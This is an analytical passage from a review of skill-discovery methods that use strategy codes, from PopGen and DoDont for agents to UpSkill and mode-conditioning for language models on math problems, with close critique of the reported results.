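The language model contributes less meaning in these experiments than the method's name suggests. The designer's instructions specify exactly which coordinates count as north and when the description should change, and a short program could apply the same rule. The experiments mainly measure coverage and distance within a region the designer chose. They show that instructions can restrict the whole set of skills, but training doesn't assign a meaning to any individual code.

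Teiletche and colleagues give the language model a larger role. Their system, PopGen, builds a population of practice partners for zero-shot coordination. A language model first writes many descriptions of possible partners, such as an Overcooked cook who specialises in bringing onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then writes a program to play each selected partner. A vision-language model watches the program play and judges whether it fits its description, and another model suggests improvements. This repeats until the program passes in enough matches or the attempts run out. PopGen has no strategy code, but each partner comes with a description of what it should do.

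PopGen measures diversity by the distance between the written descriptions, so two partners can count as different even if their programs play alike. Adherence, a separate score, is the share of matches in which the judge recognises the described behaviour. It averaged 0.66 for PopGen and 0.43 for policies trained on reward functions that the language model wrote, one for each description. In Overcooked, the scores were 0.63 and 0.41.

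About a third of PopGen's matches therefore failed to show the intended behaviour, according to the judge. The true figure could be higher, because the programs were repeatedly revised to satisfy this kind of judgement. Gemini-3-Flash both wrote the programs and judged them.

Teiletche and colleagues then trained a final agent with these partners and tested it with scripted partners, whose behaviours they had chosen in advance and not shown to the language models. The agent had the highest average score in all four games, but in two of them its lead over CoMeDi was within the variation between runs. In Overcooked, it divided its work almost evenly among loading onions, starting the pot, scooping soup and serving, while the comparison agents concentrated on some of these jobs.

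When the practice population contained only one or two distinct behaviours, the Overcooked agent always failed completely with at least one unfamiliar partner. With three or more, its average score with the most difficult partner rose to as much as 39. These tests used no human partners, so they don't show whether the described strategies resemble those that people use.

### Videos and recorded movements

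Some behaviours are easier to show than to describe. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, typically use four videos of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour. A classifier learns to tell them apart from pairs of consecutive frames. Their method, DoDont, then multiplies METRA's reward by the classifier's output p:

r = p(s, s′) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

If p is 0.9 for running and 0.1 for rolling, a robot gets nine times as much reward for running a given distance in its code's direction as for rolling that distance in that direction.

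DoDont used running videos as good examples and random movements as bad ones. Its four-legged robot learned to run upright in many directions, although the videos showed only a few. METRA's robot mostly rolled. DoDont's robot could learn to run from just one good video and one bad one. In another test, the videos marked the left side of the area as dangerous. DoDont's robots mostly explored the right side, while METRA's explored both.

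Kim and colleagues measured how much ground the robots covered and how well they scored on the intended task without further training. These figures show that the skills as a group matched what the designer wanted. The videos don't link any code to a particular running direction, so the codes remain interchangeable.

Multiplying the reward may also let the robot collect reward by going back and forth. In METRA, moving away and coming back earns a total of zero. With DoDont, ten steps of running outwards could earn 9 and ten steps of rolling back could lose only 1, for a total of 8. Running straight ahead for all 20 steps would earn 18, so the robot would benefit from looping only where it runs out of space.

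Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, use demonstrations to choose the discriminator's inputs. Without this guidance, their half-cheetah learned several frozen poses that a discriminator could tell apart with over 90% accuracy. They therefore trained a classifier to distinguish states visited by an expert from random ones, and gave DIAYN's discriminator only the few combinations of measurements that the classifier used. The skills then differed more in how far the robots travelled. In a simple box where the expert walked to the lower right, ten skills spread out roughly along that diagonal. The demonstrations set the axis along which skills should differ but not the direction, so a skill could also go the opposite way from the expert.

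*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives individual codes a meaning using 20 recorded human movements, including walking, running, sidestepping and punching. Before the simulated humanoid begins to move, a network learns to map all the states in one recording to the same direction, and different recordings to different directions. Each recording's direction becomes the code for that movement.

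Training then freezes this network and uses it as DIAYN's discriminator. The reward becomes

r = constant + κ μ(s) · z,

where μ(s) is the direction for the current state and κ is a fixed scale. Under the walking code, the humanoid earns the most in states that resemble the walking recording. Because the network is frozen, punching under that code would earn less. DIAYN's reward has become a reward for imitation.

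The formula doesn't depend on the order of the states, so performing the parts of a walk in the wrong order could earn as much reward as walking correctly. Training also ends an episode when the body strays too far from the recording, which probably helps enforce the timing.

Some codes come from recordings, and others are random directions. The humanoid explores new movements under the random codes while it keeps practising the recorded ones. The random codes use a copy of the frozen network that can adapt but must stay close to the original. The method reproduced the main types of recorded movement and found variations on them. With METRA, the same humanoid moved its limbs independently and without apparent purpose.

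Rho and colleagues tested agreement directly by measuring, in centimetres, how far the imitated movements strayed from the recordings. This test doesn't work for random codes, which have no recording to compare with. A code halfway between walking and punching might produce punching while walking, or a movement nobody intended.

### What the designer has to know

Unsupervised skill discovery was meant to find useful behaviours without a person specifying them. Klemsdal and colleagues argue that choosing the discriminator's features by hand contradicts that aim, and learning the features from an expert's behaviour still requires an expert. Kim and colleagues accept some supervision because unsupervised methods struggle with complex movements and can learn dangerous ones. They consider a few videos a reasonable amount of supervision.

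Having to know which strategies to ask for may be a bigger limitation than the number of videos or labels needed. A coach who labels matches as "attack left", "attack right" or "defend" won't get a named code for a strategy nobody has thought of. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns only skills that people find meaningful, but consider this desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour. PopGen has a language model list the strategies, which can include ones the designer overlooked, but only those the model can describe and program.

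A simpler option is to train without labels and name the codes afterwards. Watching 50 skills once each and naming them takes 50 labels, compared with SRSD's 1,400. This solves the numbering problem, because a person who sees the team defend under code 5 can name that code "defend". *Language Guided Skill Discovery* automates this step by training a network alongside the policy to predict the code from a description of the state the policy reached. A user can then type where an object should go, and the network picks a code. In the published example, a robot arm moved the object to six different positions this way.

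Naming codes after training works less well when a code's effect depends on the situation, because one label can't describe it. Naming also can't add a missing strategy. If all six of a robot's skills are frozen poses, labelling them won't teach it to run. If a designer wants four particular strategies and each has an independent 70% chance of appearing in a training run, all four will appear in only 24% of runs. Restricting the discriminator to relevant features, as Smith and colleagues do, could raise those chances, and the codes could still be named after training.

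## UpSkill: strategy codes in language models

A language model can also take a strategy code, as a few words before the question. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer mathematical problems differently under each code. Two of the researchers, Zheng and Eysenbach, also developed CSF.

UpSkill aims to make a language model's repeated attempts more useful. When a program can check answers, for example by running tests on code, one correct attempt is enough. But a model that tries five times often makes the same mistake five times, and rewarding only correct answers tends to make its attempts more alike.

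### Measuring useful differences

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt. If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) shows why it helps to divide attempts among different methods. Suppose one method solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. A model that picks a method at random for each of two attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. A model that tries each method once succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91%.

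Suppose the two "methods" are the same calculation in two layouts, and each works 50% of the time. Trying each layout once gives 75%, the same as trying one layout twice, so the layouts add nothing. Pass@k is therefore a better test of useful variety than a discriminator's accuracy. But pass@k also rises when single attempts become more accurate, so it is informative about variety only alongside pass@1.

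### The token-level reward

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. UpSkill treats the question and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. For a question x, a code z and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the diversity reward is

r_token = Σ_t [ log p(y_t | x, z, y_<t) − log( (1/N) Σ_z′ p(y_t | x, z′, y_<t) ) ],

where y_<t is the text before token t. The first term uses the token's probability under the code in force, and the second uses its average probability over all N codes. As in TrajeDi, the policy's own probabilities replace the discriminator.

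One round of training with five codes goes as follows.

1. The program picks a question, draws a code at random and puts it in front, for example as "Strategy 3".
2. The model writes several answers under that code.
3. A checker marks each answer right or wrong. The program then calculates r_token by finding the probability of each token under all five codes.
4. Each answer's total reward is its correctness reward plus α r_token. An optional penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour.
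5. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes answers more likely if they earned more than the average for their group, and less likely if they earned less.

At test time, the model writes one answer under each code.

Shah and colleagues present r_token as an estimate of the mutual information between the code and the answer. But like ScaPT's reward, it can keep growing after the earlier text has revealed the code, so with five codes it can exceed the upper limit on mutual information, log 5 (1.609 nats). If an answer contains four tokens that no other code would have produced at that point, r_token can reach 4 × 1.609 = 6.44. In one training run with the Qwen model described below, it averaged 8.05.

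In a language model, such a reward may favour habits of wording over a different method, because the wording can recur on every line and the method may affect only a few tokens.

### Arithmetic with three digits

Shah and colleagues first tested the reward on a task where the possible strategies are easy to list. A small network receives three digits and has to write a calculation that uses two of them to get the third. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide or take a remainder. Given 2, 3 and 6, for example, it could write 2 × 3, 6 ÷ 2 or 6 ÷ 3.

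| Training | One attempt | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Short initial training only | 31.3% | 66.5% |
| Correctness reward | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Correctness and r_token | 39.0% | 89.7% |
| Correctness reward and drift penalty | 90.8–91.7% | 92.7–94.4% |

With the correctness reward alone, the network gave almost the same answer under every code, so four extra attempts didn't help. With r_token, it learned to use different operators and digits under different codes. Two codes produced common but risky calculations, and others covered the remaining operators. One code produced only divisions and remainders with large digits. These differences in strategy raised pass@5 by about 10 percentage points, but pass@1 was 40 points lower.

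The result is less impressive given the last row of the table, where the drift penalty alone kept enough variety to beat the main UpSkill run on both measures. Adding r_token to the penalty lowered pass@5 at every weight tested. Adding it did help a network with half as much initial training, by 3 points on average with the best weight in each setting. Shah and colleagues expected smaller gains for stronger models, which have fewer failures to remove.

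### Results on word problems

The larger experiments used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. The three models were Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion). The table gives the run with the highest pass@5 for each kind of training. The last column shows how often the most common of the five answers was correct.

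| Model and training | One attempt | At least one of five | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 53.4% | 86.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, correctness | 58.5% | 89.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen, correctness and r_token | 64.7% | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama, original | 77.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| Llama, correctness | 84.2% | 93.2% | 87.8% |
| Llama, correctness and r_token | 78.0% | 94.0% | 81.6% |
| R1, original | 31.2% | 70.4% | 41.0% |
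| R1, correctness | 36.2% | 75.6% | 46.8% |
| R1, correctness and r_token | 20.4% | 60.6% | 24.8% |

Qwen improved on every measure, but its pass@1 rose more than its pass@5, so the gain may come from better single answers rather than more varied ones.

Llama's gain depends on which runs are compared. Shah and colleagues report a mean gain of about 3% in pass@k for both Qwen and Llama, based on comparing the average UpSkill run with the average correctness-only run. Compared with the best correctness-only run, Llama's pass@5 was 0.8 points higher, or four problems out of 500, but its pass@1 was 6.2 points lower. The two Llama runs with the same learning rate provide stronger evidence for variety. Their pass@1 was almost equal, at 77.5% and 78.0%, but pass@5 was 87.6% without r_token and 94.0% with it.

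R1 got worse on all three measures. Shah and colleagues suspect that its small size and heavy earlier training made it more fragile. They also trained models on r_token with no signal about which answers were correct. Pass@5 still rose by 5.2 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, though these figures come from checkpoints saved shortly before training collapsed. R1 lost 8.4 points, but with a drift penalty it gained 0.8.

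Training with 10 or 20 codes did not raise pass@k. Many GSM8K problems may have only one or two broad solutions, so extra codes would not help. The gains also did not extend to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Qwen's best pass@5 there was 82.9% with or without r_token, and Llama scored 68.3% with it, compared with 72.6% for the original model.

### Different wording, same solution

Shah and colleagues observed that token-level differences between answers tended to reflect formatting or paraphrase rather than different strategies. Their published example shows this with a word problem in which Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Under strategy 1, Qwen divides 400 by 4, divides 400 by 2 and subtracts. Under strategy 3, it does the same calculations in the same order, but calls the unknown amounts D and R and numbers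 its steps.

In one Llama model, the codes came to stand for manners of writing:

| Code | Typical answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chaotic and self-referential | 54.6% |
| 2 | Clean, step by step | 75.2% |
| 3 | Narrative, starting by repeating the problem | 79.2% |
| 4 | Very long explanations | 76.4% |
| 5 | Similar to code 2 | 72.2% |

A Qwen model answered in Spanish under one code, in Chinese under another and in programming syntax under a third. Changing the language makes a code very easy to recognise without necessarily changing the calculation. It could still help by changing which mistakes the model makes. Shah and colleagues didn't count how many answers used a different method, so it is unclear how much of the gain in pass@5 came from different solutions.

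Some of the gain might come from formatting. In an earlier course report by three of the researchers, *Parallel Scaling with Entropic Reasoners* (Shah, Yang and Yang), Qwen scored 51% on GSM8K, far below its published 85.4%, which came from prompts with worked examples. The students also suggested that their program sometimes failed to find the answer in the text, and that a length limit cut some solutions short. If so, a model could score higher just by writing answers that were shorter or easier for the program to read. The later experiments used a more robust program to find the answer, but Qwen's original score was still only 53.4%.

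The reward can also make answers useless. A common failure in training was for each code to produce its own kind of gibberish, which made the code easy to identify. Two Llama runs had nearly the same average r_token near the end of training (6.33 and 6.35), but their accuracies were 67.3% and 1.0%.

### A reward computed from embeddings

Shah and colleagues tried a second reward, intended to favour differences in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Paraphrasing an answer should then change its embedding very little, and so receive little reward.

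The model writes six answers under each of five codes. A nearest-neighbour method estimates the mutual information between the codes and the embeddings of the 30 answers. The estimate is high when answers under the same code lie close together and far from answers under other codes. All 30 answers share the same estimate, so the training algorithm cannot identify which of them made the codes more distinct.

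The embedding reward did not work reliably, and none of the three models learned to increase it without r_token. The course report gives accuracy on 100 test problems for the two rewards used together. Each cell of the table shows pass@1, then pass@5, in per cent. The last column gives the range over four or five settings of the two weights.

| Model | Neither reward | r_token only | Both rewards |
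|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 63, 88 | 75, 86 | 67–78, 86–95 |
| R1 | 33, 70 | 39, 80 | 31–39, 74–82 |
| Qwen | 51, 83 | 73, 87 | 3–20, 20–57 |

Qwen's pass@1 fell sharply, to 20% even in the best setting, and several codes produced incoherent text or repeated the same words. The students suggest that Qwen had too few sensible ways to vary its output, so the remaining codes produced gibberish. Llama's best setting reached 95%, compared with 88% without either reward. This is promising, but it is the best of five settings on only 100 problems.

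In Shah and colleagues' results, raising the weight on the embedding reward from 0 to 5 while keeping the weight on r_token at 5 lowered pass@5 from 80% to 76% for R1 and from 87% to 33% for Qwen. These results contradict their claim in the course report that a larger embedding weight always raised pass@5 when the r_token weight stayed the same.

An earlier conference version, *Structured Response Diversity with Mutual Information* (Shah, Yang and colleagues), presented the two rewards as complementary but acknowledged that the embedding estimate was unstable. UpSkill's main results use r_token alone, though the researchers still consider a reward for meaning promising if someone can find a less noisy estimate. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards differences in meaning, but without a strategy code.

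### What the theorem assumes

Shah and colleagues prove a link between mutual information and pass@k under two assumptions. The first is that the codes, averaged together, produce the same distribution of answers as the original model. The second is that every code's success rate differs from the average by at least η times the total variation distance between its answer distribution and the original model's. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

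Let G be the share of the original model's failures, meaning cases where all k attempts are wrong, that the codes remove. With one attempt for each of k codes,

1 − exp( −kη²I² / 2φ² ) ≤ G ≤ 1 − exp( −kI / 4(1 − u)² ),

where I is the mutual information between code and answer for the question, φ = k log k / (k − 1), and u is the success rate of the best code.

If five codes produce answers that never overlap, I = log 5 and each code is at a distance of 0.8 from the average. When η is 0.5, every code's success rate differs from the average by at least 40 percentage points, and the codes remove at least 33% of the failures. When η is 0.1, the minimum difference is 8 points and the guaranteed reduction in failures is only 1.6%. If the codes only paraphrase the same solution, η is zero and no reduction is guaranteed, even though the mutual information is still at its maximum.

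The second assumption therefore rules out the problem the researchers observed. They justify the assumption by supposing that the strategies differ in more than style. The upper bound holds without it, and shows that codes cannot help much if they barely affect the answers. Without the assumption, mutual information is necessary for a gain but not sufficient.

The main GSM8K runs don't satisfy the first assumption either. The researchers recommend a drift penalty as a rough way to enforce it, but these runs had none, and Qwen's average accuracy rose 11 points above the original model's.

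### Codes for known methods

Wu and colleagues avoid the paraphrase problem by fixing what each code means in the training data. Their method, mode-conditioning, has no reward for being distinguishable. In one test, models had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The training examples used either depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation as far as it can, or breadth-first search, which compares many first steps before going further.

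After ordinary training on the mixture, models often stuck to one kind of search across repeated attempts at a problem. Wu and colleagues then trained either a separate model for each kind of search or one model with a different prefix for each, and divided the attempts equally among the kinds. With separate models, the chance of success in 1,024 attempts rose by up to 8 percentage points, and by up to 20 on problems that usually only one kind of search could solve. One model with prefixes also did better than ordinary training at most model sizes.

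They ran a control that UpSkill lacks, splitting the training examples into two groups at random. This sometimes helped, but less than splitting them by type of search. Having two codes was therefore not enough to explain the gain, and the difference between the types of search mattered.

The approach also worked without hand-written labels. On a set of math problems, the researchers grouped training examples by their effect on the model's parameters and improved on ordinary training by up to 10%. These gains aren't directly comparable with UpSkill's because the tasks and numbers of attempts differ.

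A code should also keep its meaning across problems. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, tested this by applying a code from one problem to a related one and checking whether the model followed the same strategy. Their tasks included sorting a list by one of three standard algorithms. Their training method puts most weight on the tokens that the original model found hardest to predict, which are likely to reflect the choice of strategy. With this method, codes carried a strategy over to new problems, while with a standard method the model did not use the code.

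Altabaa and Lafferty didn't measure pass@k, so their experiment doesn't show whether using consistent codes helps a model solve more problems. Their solutions also followed a rigid format that left little room for paraphrase, whereas in ordinary prose the hardest tokens to predict may just be choices of wording.
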